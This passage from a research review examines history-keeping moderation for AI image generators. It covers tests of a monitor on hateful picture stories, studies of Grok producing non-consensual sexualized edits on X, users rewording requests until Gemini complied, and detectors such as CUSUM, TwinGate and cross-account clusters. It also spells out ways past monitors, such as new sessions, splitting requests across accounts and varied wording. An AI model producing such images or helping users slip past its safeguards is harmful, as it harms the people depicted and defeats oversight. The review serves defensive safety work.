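In all of these tests, the judge had received the entire story by the end of a session, so having more of the history can't explain the difference between 67.5% and 97.3%. The most obvious difference between the methods is that the monitor read prompts, while the others had only pictures.

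Prompts are probably easier to judge because they state who is in each panel and what is happening, whereas a model has to infer this from a picture and may get it wrong. Prompts also contain any dialogue as ordinary text. This seems to matter for many of the stories, since about a third of those that the two older generators completed in Chinese weren't hateful, largely because the lettering was garbled. The results for describe-then-judge also fit this explanation, since turning the pictures into words before the decision raised recall by 9 to 13.5 percentage points without adding any information.

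The number of decisions may also have mattered. The monitor decides at every turn, so it has up to five chances to catch a story, while a check on the finished pictures has one. The prompt-only test was also smaller and didn't depend on how well a generator had drawn the story.

Providers that have the prompts should still use them. Reading them before generation lets a provider stop a story before the last panel exists, but judging the full list of prompts just after the session might catch nearly as many stories. The low recall of the checks on finished pictures seems to come more from not having the prompts than from acting late.

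The study and its appendices don't compare the same judge's verdicts on each prompt separately with its verdict on the whole list. That comparison would measure what the history adds. The low failure rates show that most of the prompts passed the services' own safeguards one at a time, but not that they would have passed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with an instruction to look for hateful intent.

Single prompts may have contained useful clues. In Leng and colleagues' example pair of stories, the hateful and harmless versions have different final prompts, including different dialogue, so a judge that read only the final prompt might have been able to tell them apart. A judge could not do this with the four comic strips in the theory section.

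*DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that handle text and pictures, includes a better control for the effect of history. It changes one earlier message from the user and keeps the final request, the pictures and the assistant's earlier replies the same. In one case, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the user has given the vehicle's height as either 2.26 metres or 2.00 metres. Across 60 cases with three runs each, GPT-6 Sol supported the user's plan in 17.2% of the dangerous versions and 85.0% of the safe ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3% and 73.3%. The gap must therefore come from the models' use of the history.

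The same design would work for picture stories. Researchers could send a monitor the pest-control van from those strips after either the rats or the refugee family. If the monitor blocked the van only after the family, its decision would have to depend on the conversation history.

### Short sessions with fixed scripts

Half of the test sessions were hateful, a much higher share than in normal use. The precision of 98.2% would be much lower on a service where hateful stories are rare, as the later section on costs explains.

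The sessions were also short, and every prompt belonged to the same story. A longer session gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If the 1.82% false-positive rate applied to three-turn sessions and each turn carried the same independent risk, a 30-turn session would have about a 17% chance of a false alarm. The real figure would probably be lower, because the judge mostly rereads prompts that it has already accepted. But a long session may mix unrelated projects, and the judge could connect pictures that the user never meant to combine.

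The monitor also depends on prompts that describe each panel fully. In ordinary editing, a user may write only a few words about the latest picture. The monitor receives no images except a picture supplied at the start, so it could miss what the user is making. Adding the generated pictures to the history would help, but the results above suggest that the judge is worse at interpreting pictures than prompts.

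The harmless stories were ordinary ones, such as a friendly version of the same scene. They don't appear to include satire, history lessons or comics against racism, which may depict hateful ideas to criticize them. A teacher explaining the 1936 illustration might request nearly the same two pictures as someone spreading its message. The very low false-positive rates may not hold for users who depict hateful ideas to teach about them or criticize them.

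Most importantly, nobody in the test was trying to get past the monitor. Leng and colleagues describe an attacker who can adapt to earlier results, but they tested fixed prompts, each written to look harmless by itself, not to mislead a judge that reads all of them together. The monitor's recall would probably fall once users learned from its refusals.

Ending the session may even help such users, because the monitor's list of prompts covers only one session. A new chat starts with an empty list and no record of the earlier refusal. If each reworded attempt had an independent 2.7% chance of getting through, a persistent user would be more likely than not to succeed by the 26th. To take earlier refusals into account, the service would have to keep a history for the account as well as the session.

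## Observations of a deployed service: Grok on X

Scripted tests can't show how people choose to use a service, and most providers keep their records private. Grok, xAI's chatbot, is an exception because many people use it in public. On the social network X, a user can mention Grok in a reply to a post, and its answer appears in the same thread. After xAI added image editing in December 2025, outside researchers could examine both the requests and the pictures.

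The public setting also made abuse easier. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain that a person producing non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII) used to have to find a suitable tool, upload a photograph, generate the picture and publish it somewhere else. On X, the photograph is often already in the thread, and Grok posts the picture publicly.

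### The first weeks of image editing

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the research group AI Forensics, covers 50,000 mentions of Grok and 20,000 images it generated, collected from 25 December to 1 January. People in minimal attire appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people presented as women. About 95% of the mentions were replies, nearly all to other people's posts.

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million pictures Grok made over 11 days from 29 December. A table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualized. That share implies a total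 of about 3 million sexualized pictures. The Center also estimated that about 23,000 sexualized pictures depicted children.

The sample is so large that the margin of error on the 65% is less than one percentage point. The figure for children is less precise, with a margin of roughly a fifth of the figure, because it depends on only about 100 sampled pictures. The definition of "sexualized" probably matters more than either margin. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives the New York Times's own estimate of 41%, or 1.8 million pictures, but this covers only women and only nine days.

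*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that in early January the Grok account posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards". On 9 January X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced technical measures to stop users from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of pictures showing people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The second announcement came too late to explain the whole drop. The restriction to subscribers probably contributed, and X may have installed some safeguards before announcing them. Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures than the account on X, so some users may have moved there.

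### Two million public conversations

Fontana and colleagues collected their data after these restrictions, from 19 February to 27 March 2026. X had declined their request for research access, so they created ten accounts that loaded Grok's public replies page at random times and retrieved about 20 recent conversations with each request. This gave them 2,039,067 conversations, of which 51,477 (2.5%) contained a picture generated by Grok.

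A "conversation" in this study is the context post, the user's request and Grok's reply, with an average length of 2.9 posts. It may be one exchange from a much longer thread, and it is not a user's history.

The researchers labelled the conversations in two stages. First, they used Qwen3.5, a vision-language model that can interpret text and pictures together, to label whether the user had explicitly requested NSII and whether Grok had complied. The model checked compliance by comparing the original picture with the new one. It could not process 1,436 conversations because their pictures were no longer available. Of the remaining 50,041, it labelled 2,643 as meeting both criteria.

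One person then reviewed all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526. The researchers used a single annotator to limit how many people had to see disturbing pictures.

The rejected flags show how rare harm lowers precision. The model wrongly flagged only about 2.3% of the conversations without confirmed NSII, but these 1,117 conversations made up 42% of all its flags. If X had used this model to block pictures automatically, more than two in five blocks would have been mistakes by the annotator's standard. The model made these errors even though it had access to the whole exchange, including the finished picture and the context post.

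### What the 3% estimate means

The 1,526 confirmed cases are 3.05% of the analysed conversations. In 57 of them, users presented themselves as the person in the picture and may have consented. Excluding these cases, the share is 2.94%. The wording of a request is only a proxy for consent, since someone can falsely claim to be the person depicted or have permission to edit a friend's photograph.

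The range from 2.94% to 3.05% therefore covers only the uncertainty from one decision about consent. Sampling error alone is about 0.15 percentage points either way. Missing pictures could matter more, because users or X may have removed some of them for being abusive. If all 1,436 missing conversations had contained NSII, the share would have been 5.8%.

The model may also have missed cases. Three of the researchers checked it on 200 conversations, and its recall was over 98% for both questions. But only 100 of these came from the group it had labelled harmless, which contained more than 47,000 conversations. One missed case among those 100 would correspond to roughly 470 in the full group and would raise the estimate to about 4%. The estimate could also be too high, because the three annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person, and a different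 reviewer might have confirmed fewer cases.

The fall from the Center's 65% to 3% isn't a measure of how well X's restrictions worked, because the two studies counted different things:

| Source | Period | What it counted | Share of pictures or conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from 29 December | Sexualized adults or children | 65% |
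| Conger and colleagues | Nine days around the New Year | Sexualized women | 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13 and 14 January | People in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | NSII that a user explicitly requested and Grok produced | About 3% |

The Center did not assess consent, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* reports. The two AI Forensics figures are the best evidence of a change because they come from the same kind of measure, taken before and after the first restriction.

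Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions, so they can't tell whether NSII became more or less common. But they found it throughout their 37 days of data, so X's measures had clearly not ended the problem. Its share was in the low single digits on most days and slightly above 6% on the worst day.

### Kinds of edit and targets

The researchers sorted the requests with LLooM, a method in which a language model groups short summaries of the conversations into recurring concepts. This produced 11 usable concepts, the most common of which involved clothing. Of the confirmed cases, 60.4% made clothing more revealing, 54.1% changed the outfit to a sexualized one, and 42.2% removed clothing or increased nudity. Other edits added props, visual effects or another person (25.5%), changed the pose or camera angle (20.2%), or enlarged parts of the body (10.3%).

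Fontana and colleagues describe this as incremental editing, in which users gradually turn an ordinary picture into a sexualized one. Their evidence is that 75% of the cases matched at least two concepts. But the concepts overlap, and a single instruction to change someone's outfit could match all three of the most common ones, so the average of 2.94 concepts per case doesn't mean that users took about three steps. Some users did return for further edits. In one of the published summaries, a user was dissatisfied with Grok's previous picture and asked for a change. They don't report how common such follow-ups were.

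Only 5.2% of the cases replaced clothing with swimwear, although requests for bikinis had been central to the scandal in January. X's announcement of 14 January had named bikinis, so many users may have switched to outfits that the new measures handled less well. This cannot be confirmed, because nobody has published a breakdown of the January requests using the same categories.

Most cases (85.9%) targeted one person, and 80.9% of the people targeted were feminine-presenting. Content creators made up 25.1% of the targets, celebrities 23.9% and private individuals 22.7%. These role figures are rough because the model that assigned the roles matched human labels only 52% of the time, and it often confused private individuals with content creators. Still, private individuals were clearly among the targets, and a filter that recognizes only famous faces would not protect them.

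### Repeat requesters

The study also counted cases per user, which is the closest it comes to following users' trajectories. Of the 19,998 people who asked Grok for a picture, 839 (4.2%) had at least one confirmed case. Most had only one, but the 170 with two or more accounted for 857 of the 1,526 cases (56.2%). The nine most active users accounted for 309 cases, an average of 34 each.

These counts roughly show what account histories could add. If X had detected every case and closed each account after its first, the 170 repeat requesters would have produced 170 cases instead of 857. This would have prevented 687 cases, or 45% of the total. The remaining 55% were each a requester's first case. Fontana and colleagues similarly conclude that restricting repeat requesters could reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

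The 45% could be too low, because the researchers collected only a sample of Grok's public conversations. Someone who made ten such requests might appear in the data only once. It could be too high if people would have opened new accounts after X closed theirs. By then X had restricted image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, so a replacement account would probably have cost money, which should discourage at least some people.

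A user with 34 cases may have sent much the same request about 34 different photographs, so a long record doesn't necessarily mean that the user was learning how to get past the filters. *Grok'd*, a report from the Centre for Information Resilience, found that more than half of the Grok requests it collected contained similar or repeated language, including dozens of nearly identical prompts. Users had little reason to change their wording if it kept working.

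### The case for reading the conversation

Fontana and colleagues argue that safeguards should assess the context post, the request, every attached picture and the result together. A request to change someone's clothes or pose may look harmless on its own, but whether it is depends on who is in the photograph and what the edited picture will look like. Keyword lists and nudity detectors would miss many harmful edits of this kind.

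Costume swaps made up 28.4% of the confirmed cases. Users typically supplied one picture of the target and another of the outfit and asked Grok to combine them. The text could be innocuous, and each picture might pass a filter separately. GPT-5 had its highest unsafe rate in the UniSAFE benchmark on the same form of request. Human reviewers need the context too, and annotators in the Grok study sometimes disagreed because they didn't have the original picture.

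CIR is more optimistic about simple filters. It argues that platforms could easily detect and block the repeated language with little effect on other users, and that monitoring could deal with people who changed their wording. The two positions are compatible, since a simple prompt filter might remove a large share of the abuse and leave the rest to the more resource-intensive check of the whole conversation.

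The study can't show how large that remainder would be, because the researchers didn't compare the model's verdicts on the request alone with its verdicts on the full conversation, though their existing data would allow it. They also counted a case only if the user's request explicitly asked for NSII. This rule excludes sequences in which no individual request reveals the aim, for which the history matters most.

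The proposed check is also narrower than trajectory-aware moderation because it would cover only one request and everything attached to it, much like the combined analysis of picture and prompt that OpenAI described in September. The controlled test of picture stories in the previous section provides stronger evidence for monitoring a longer series.

### Signs of adaptation

The Grok study reveals little about what users do after a refusal, because the researchers analysed only conversations in which Grok had generated a picture. If a user tried five times and succeeded on the fifth, the first four attempts wouldn't be in the analysis. The data also exclude private use of Grok, deleted conversations and anything people did on other services.

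Smaller pieces of evidence suggest that users do adapt. Fontana and colleagues describe an independent audit by Lefkowitz (2026) of 43 incidents of targeted sexualization involving Grok's pictures. It found that users had replaced obvious terms to evade the safeguards. Lefkowitz also argued that restricting the feature to subscribers made money from the feature without addressing the risk. Because the audit examined known incidents, it can show that users substituted terms, but not how often this worked.

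People also learn from each other. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) recounts a WIRED report about a since-deleted Reddit thread where users exchanged techniques for sexualizing photographs with Google's Gemini. A newcomer who read the thread could have succeeded on the first attempt, with no refusals on record.

In a test the Guardian published on 1 October 2026, reporter Johana Bhuiyan asked several AI assistants to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok did so. Gemini refused, saying it couldn't remove clothing or head coverings without the person's consent, but it produced a picture of the same woman with uncovered hair after Bhuiyan reworded the request. Rewording also got Gemini to remove a Sikh man's turban. *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* (Young, 2026) and *Unveiled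 by a Prompt* (SmarterArticles, 2026) both summarize the results.

There were only a handful of trials, and the same assistant might have answered differently on another day. If Gemini refused half of all such requests at random, whatever the wording, a refusal followed by a success would occur in a quarter of two-step attempts, and in both of Bhuiyan's attempts about 6% of the time. A proper test would repeat the original and reworded requests many times in separate sessions.

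Even so, Gemini's case illustrates the simplest use of a session history. The first request stated the aim openly, but the second did not. A monitor with access to both requests could have recognized that the second would lead to the result Gemini had just refused to produce.

Checking the user's history wouldn't have changed the outcome for ChatGPT and Grok, which removed the hijab on the first request. Both refused to remove a woman's dress, so they apparently treated exposed skin as a violation and uncovered hair as an ordinary edit. X's January announcement had likewise mentioned only revealing clothing. SmarterArticles reports that WIRED reviewed 500 Grok images from 6 to 9 January and found that in about 5%, users had either removed women's religious or cultural clothing or added it. To prevent such edits, a provider must first forbid them in its rules.

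After refusing to remove the dress, Grok offered a "less explicit version" of the edit, and a persistent user could learn from that offer what to try next.

### The EU investigation

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out two main questions. One is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, including illegal content and gender-based violence, of adding Grok's functions to the platform. The other is whether X sent the Commission a specific risk assessment before introducing those functions.

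The outcome was still open on 3 December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle notes that X has published three annual risk reports and none mentions Grok as a potential risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

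In a separate case, the Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 over matters such as misleading blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X is challenging the fine in court.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems whose purpose is to create non-consensual intimate pictures or child sexual abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), which describes the agreement reached in May, the ban also covers systems that providers put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such pictures. Regulators and courts may have to decide whether a per-item filter is a reasonable measure for a service where a small group of returning users causes more than half of the known cases.

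The investigation could also produce evidence that independent researchers can't get. X refused Fontana and colleagues access to its data, and Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. The Commission can demand X's internal records, which could include refused requests and show what the same users tried next.

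## Designs for moderation that keeps a history

X's internal records might show investigators, months later, what users tried after a refusal. To use such records while someone is still making pictures, a service needs a trajectory-aware system with five parts:

- A stored record of earlier prompts, uploads, refusals and pictures, or a compressed version of them.
- A linking rule that picks out the earlier requests that belong with the current one, for example those from the same session, the same account or any account with similar requests.
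- A score or judge that estimates the risk of the linked requests.
- A stopping rule that sets how much risk is enough to act on.
- A graded response, from a warning or a block to ending the session, restricting the account or sending the case to a human reviewer.

The picture-story monitor kept a list of the session's prompts and used a language model to assess them. Its only response was to block the prompt and end the session. Most other designs come from work on text chats, software agents and image classifiers, so an image provider would have to adapt them.

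### A running total of risk

The cheapest way to use a history is to give each request a score and add the scores up. Statisticians call one version of this CUSUM, for cumulative sum. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for detecting a change in a process, such as a production line that has started to turn out faulty parts. The rule is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + s(t))

where s(t) is the score of request t and S(t) is the running total, which starts at 0. Suppose a service blocks any single request that scores 1.5 or more, and also raises an alarm when the total passes 2.5. Two users each send five requests:

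| Request | First user's score | First user's total | Second user's score | Second user's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 3.0 | −0.3 | 0 |

None of the first user's requests comes near the single-request limit, but the total passes 2.5 on the fifth. The second user's total never exceeds 0.5, because the harmless requests cancel the doubtful ones. The total can't fall below 0, so people can't save up credit. Without that floor, someone who sent 20 requests at −0.5 would start the first user's series at −10 and finish it at −7.

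In the classical theory, which *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) reviews, s(t) is the logarithm of the ratio between the request's probability in a harmful series and its probability in an ordinary one. A request that is twice as common in harmful series scores about 0.7, and one that is half as common scores about −0.7. The first user's total of 3.0 means that the five requests together are about 20 times as likely in a harmful series as in an ordinary one. But if one series in 1,000 is harmful to begin with, the chance that this one is harmful is still only about 2%.

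The theory also helps in choosing the threshold, since a threshold of log γ guarantees an average of at least γ requests before a false alarm. The example's threshold of 2.5 guarantees an average of only 12. Guaranteeing an average of a million requires a threshold of about 13.8, and a user whose requests score 0.6 on average would take roughly 23 requests to reach it. In the Midjourney logs, only 0.6% of threads reached ten prompts. A total that restarted with each new picture would therefore almost never raise an alarm at that threshold, so the service would need better scores, longer records or a greater tolerance for false alarms.

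Every design has to trade fast detection against false alarms. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) says that the wish to detect a change quickly leads to being "trigger-happy", while too much caution makes the alarm late. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) treats balancing the two as the field's central problem. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that, under certain conditions, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any rule with the same guarantee against false alarms.

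### Independence, decay and retries

That proof assumes the observations are independent, and a person's requests usually aren't. Suppose a harmless portrait prompt scores 0.5, and the user sends it six times because the hands keep coming out wrong. The total reaches 3.0 and raises an alarm, although the five repeats provide almost no new evidence about the user's aim.

Later work by the statistician T. L. Lai extended the theory to dependent data, at least for high thresholds. Each score then has to reflect how surprising the request is given everything before it. The fifth repeat of a portrait prompt would score close to 0. A picture of a pest-control van could score low after pictures of rats and high after a picture of a refugee family, so the proof that additive scores miss compositional harm would no longer apply. But a model would have to read the history to produce those scores, so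 the method would save much less compute.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for text conversations in which a user gradually wears down a chatbot's refusals. At each turn, a small model uses the chatbot's internal activity as it processes the conversation so far to estimate the risk of harm. The system converts this estimate to log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm) and subtracts the average for harmless conversations. If harmless turns typically have an estimated risk of 10%, a turn at 20% scores about 0.8.

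On the largest of the three test sets, the system had a false-positive rate of 7.9% and raised the alarm an average of 1.11 turns before the chatbot complied. Without the running total, alarms came earlier, at 1.49 turns before, and recall rose from 88.7% to 93.8%, but the false-positive rate rose to 13.8%. Adding up the evidence therefore prevented about two fifths of the false alarms, but it slowed detection and caused a few more misses.

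Subtracting the average harmless score could cause false alarms in longer histories. Harmless scores then average 0, and because the total can't go negative, the decreases don't fully cancel the increases. If every harmless request scored either 0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance, the average total after 100 requests would be about 3.7, well above the example's alarm threshold. The conversations in that test set averaged around five turns, too few for this to matter much. An image account can contain hundreds of requests, so a provider would have to subtract more than the average to keep harmless scores below 0 on average.

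Decay is another way to keep old requests from counting against a user forever. If the service multiplies the previous total by 0.8 before adding each new score, the first user's totals become 0.40, 0.82, 1.26, 1.70 and 2.16, and the alarm never sounds. But decay also lets a patient user stay at a certain level of risk indefinitely. With these numbers, a user whose requests all scored 0.5 would approach a total of 2.5 but never exceed it. If the total decays with time instead of with each request, the same user can wait for it to fall.

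Some scoring rules also add points for patterns of behaviour. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a formula for text chats that adds 0.2 when the risk rises over at least three turns in a row. It adds 0.7 when at least three consecutive pairs of messages share more than half of their three-word phrases, on the theory that many multi-turn attacks are retries of the same request. The formula blocks a request at 0.7, so repetition alone could trigger a block.

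That would be a poor rule for an image generator, since most of the CivitAI users in the earlier study reused prompts. An image service could count repeats only after a refusal, but it would still catch people following its advice to rephrase.

### Scores against joint reading

A running total reduces each request to a number before comparing it with the rest, whereas joint reading keeps the requests themselves. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tested a hand-built score and several judges on artificial eight-turn text chats. Each harmful chat had a harmless counterpart on the same topic and of the same length.

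Their score combined three signals: how far the chat had drifted from its opening purpose, how much sensitive information had built up, and whether the chatbot was refusing less often. It used more information than a sum of single-request risks, but its AUC was only about 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Three language models scored close to 1.0, but they read the whole transcript after the chat had ended, so their scores don't show how early they could have stopped it.

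The judges' near-perfect scores were also partly due to the artificial chats. On attacks written by people, one judge, a small version of Llama Guard 3, fell to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997. A compact model that Mishra and colleagues had trained only on the artificial chats scored 0.919. The human-written attacks and the harmless chats in that test came from different collections, so a detector could have raised its score by picking up differences in style unrelated to harm.

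Mishra and colleagues also found a flaw in an older collection of chats called CoSafe. Every chat labelled as a gradual attack had three user turns, while the comparison chats were direct attacks with a single turn, so a program could separate the two groups perfectly by counting turns. Researchers who collect image histories could easily introduce the same flaw, because users who keep meeting refusals will tend to have longer histories than users who got what they wanted at once. Drift from the opening request would probably be a weak signal for images as well, since people playing with an image generator wander from subject to subject.

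The main argument for the running total is that it takes less computation. Over 30 turns, a judge that rereads the whole session at every turn reads 465 prompts, while a scorer reads 30. A system can combine the two methods by using the running total to decide when a judge should read the full history.

### Near-identical pictures

Before image generators were widely available, security researchers began keeping histories of submitted pictures to protect image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. An attacker can alter a picture slightly, check whether the classifier still labels it correctly, and repeat until the label is wrong. This usually takes thousands of queries, most of them nearly identical.

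*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting attacks by looking for a series of similar pictures from the same user. The system stores each user's recent queries as short lists of numbers, produced by a model that gives similar-looking pictures similar lists. It compares each new picture with the 50 most similar ones in the user's record and raises an alarm if they are too close on average. The researchers set the limit so that only 0.1% of ordinary training pictures would trigger an alarm. After an alarm, the service closes the account.

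In tests on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, two standard attacks always succeeded eventually, but one set off an average of 288 alarms over 14,720 queries and the other set off 6,377 over 325,200. The system started a new record after every alarm and needed 50 earlier pictures for each comparison, so both attacks triggered alarms at close to the maximum possible rate. An attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one altered picture. Versions of the second attack that disguised the similarity between queries still set off at least 100 alarms on average.

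The number of accounts a determined user would have to open is a useful measure for image services too, especially where each account costs money. But keeping a separate record for each account leaves a gap, because a user can divide the queries among several accounts from the start.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) closed that gap by comparing queries from all accounts. It cuts each picture into small pieces, turns them into a compact fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the picture, and looks for earlier fingerprints with many pieces in common. Of the five attacks tested, it recognized four within two to six queries and the fifth within 40 on average. When the service rejected every query that Blacklight recognized, no attack succeeded. The service can delete the fingerprints every day or two, which limits storage and how long it keeps users' data.

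Both systems need a threshold for how similar two pictures must be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more disguised attacks but also flags more harmless pictures. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) formalizes this trade-off. Li and colleagues assume that ordinary users rarely send near-identical pictures. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) argue that some do, for example when a security camera sends one still after another. They also argue that attackers can exploit the shortcuts that make comparison fast.

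Lee and colleagues add a second test, which checks whether the classifier's successive answers are related. An attacker chooses each query based on the last answer, so the answers form a connected series, whereas the answers for a camera's stills should vary independently. They report a false-positive rate of 6% on mixtures of harmless and malicious queries, compared with 42% for earlier systems, and recall of 100%, compared with 97%.

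Neither test would separate harmful from harmless users of an image generator. Editing normally produces near-identical pictures, since each turn changes one detail and keeps the rest. Requests shaped by the previous result, which Lee and colleagues treat as the sign of an attacker, are equally typical of designers and of the participants in the copying experiment.

Similarity could still help link requests. If a service refuses to edit a photograph, it could use a fingerprint of the image to detect when someone submits it again with different wording, perhaps from another account. The match alone would prove nothing, but a judge could use it to identify which two requests to read together. This check would miss a different photograph of the same person, which would take some form of face recognition to catch.

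### TwinGate: linking requests without knowing who sent them

Matching pictures is no help when the pieces of a harmful project look unrelated. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, tried to link such pieces in text requests, without any information about who had sent them. The system stores every user's requests in one shared record and makes two comparisons:

1. If a new request means nearly the same as an earlier one, it gets the same verdict.
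2. Otherwise, a second model compares the apparent aims. If the new request is close enough to any earlier one, the system blocks it.

The researchers trained the second model on thousands of harmful goals that language models had split into innocent-looking parts. Training pulled the parts of each goal together and pushed harmless requests away from them. In the test on goals outside its training data, TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of the harmful goals and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests had a false-positive rate above 10%.

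The first part of a project always passes, because nothing related is in the record yet. On average, the first block came at position 2.65, after one or two answers had gone out. Waiting for two related requests instead of one would reduce recall from 77% to 73% and move the first block to position 3.40. Waiting for three would reduce recall to 51%. On an image service, even the fastest setting would often be too slow for a two-panel strip, which can only be stopped at the second request.

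TwinGate handles persistent users better than a per-item filter does. An automated attacker that kept trying new ways to split up its goal succeeded 99% of the time without TwinGate and about 9% of the time with it. Retries normally favour the user, but here they hardly helped, because TwinGate recorded each failure, which made the next attempt easier to recognize. The attacker's success rate rose to 16% when it reworded every part, and to 18% when it had complete access to the second model.

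The low false-positive rate may be harder to reproduce because the harmless requests came from general collections of chat and programming tasks. Few of them appear to come from people with an ordinary reason to ask for exactly the same parts as an attacker, which is the case where theory predicts the most trouble. TwinGate can block a request on the basis of only one related request, so a customer could be refused a picture because of a stranger's earlier request.

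For images, the first comparison would need the biggest change, because it would have to consider the instruction and the picture together. Thousands of people may write "make it look realistic" about different pictures, and a system that compared only the words would give them all the verdict that the first request received. The system should also check the finished picture even when the prompt matches an earlier one, because the same words can produce a different result.

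Storage seems less of an obstacle. Sun and colleagues fitted about 6 million text requests into the memory of one graphics processor. At 3 billion pictures a week and one request per picture, one processor would hold about 20 minutes of OpenAI's traffic, and a full week would fill about 500. TwinGate merged similar entries and kept only a quarter of the traffic with little loss of accuracy, which would cut the number to about 125. That is a real expense, but a small one for a company generating so many pictures.

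### Clusters of accounts, and a judge for the suspicious ones

TwinGate uses a similarity score to make the final decision. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, use similarity only to select what a judge should read. Their monitor watches software agents for cyberattacks split across many accounts.

An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system then adds the request to a cluster of similar requests from other users. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries, without duplicates. When enough entries are moderately suspicious and the highest scores add up to more than a set threshold, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to block the latest one. A single request with a high score can also trigger this review. About 99% of traffic passes with almost no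 extra delay.

The researchers hid attacks in harmless traffic and compared the result with the ordinary monitor alone. Recall here is the share of attacks in which the monitor blocked at least one request, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations with a block:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall (%) | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0 | 2.7 |
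| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2 | 2.4–3.1 |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55 | 1.5 |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8 | 1.5 |

The history helped by about 6 to 12 percentage points in both settings. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as the harmless traffic grows very large. Confirmed NSII made up about 3% of Grok's public picture conversations, a rate between those of the two settings. On a service where harm is much rarer, the clusters would contain far more harmless material.

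Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They found that changing vocabulary could scatter related requests among several clusters, and that ambiguous entries could stay in memory too long and cause false alarms. The researchers revised the system in response. They also found that it caught ordinary attempts to trick a model, because people reused variations of the same trick in different accounts. Related activity in other sessions made the monitor more likely to flag a harmful request, but a longer history within the same conversation stopped helping after the first few thousand words.

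That finding is encouraging for image services, where abusive wording also recurs, as it did in the requests to Grok. But harmless wording spreads between users too, as the quality tags on CivitAI did. A popular style could put thousands of accounts in the same cluster in a day, so the number of accounts in a cluster can't count as evidence of abuse. Brown and colleagues' system largely avoids this problem by adding up only the most suspicious entries, though its scores would have to come from a monitor that can assess uploads and finished pictures as well as text.

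### Alarms that come too early or too late

A monitor with high recall can still raise the alarm too early or too late to be useful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* measures this with a "harm window", which runs from an agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carries out the user's overall goal. In one example, an agent prepares a fraudulent email, collects passwords from the replies and sends them on at message 68. An alarm at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email, would be in time. An alarm at message 1 would come before there was anything to object to, and one at message 71 would come after the passwords had been sent.

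The table shows results for one judge, Gemma 4, on harmful tasks that a user had split into parts. The researchers allowed at most 10% of harmless tasks to raise an alarm:

| What the judge read and assessed | Tasks flagged at any time (%) | First flag inside the window (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Current message only, for the agent's action | 78.4 | 33.4 |
| Whole history, for the overall intent | 95.6 | 16.6 |
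| Whole history, for the agent's current action | 94.3 | 43.3 |
| Quotations selected from the history | 93.2 | 49.5 |

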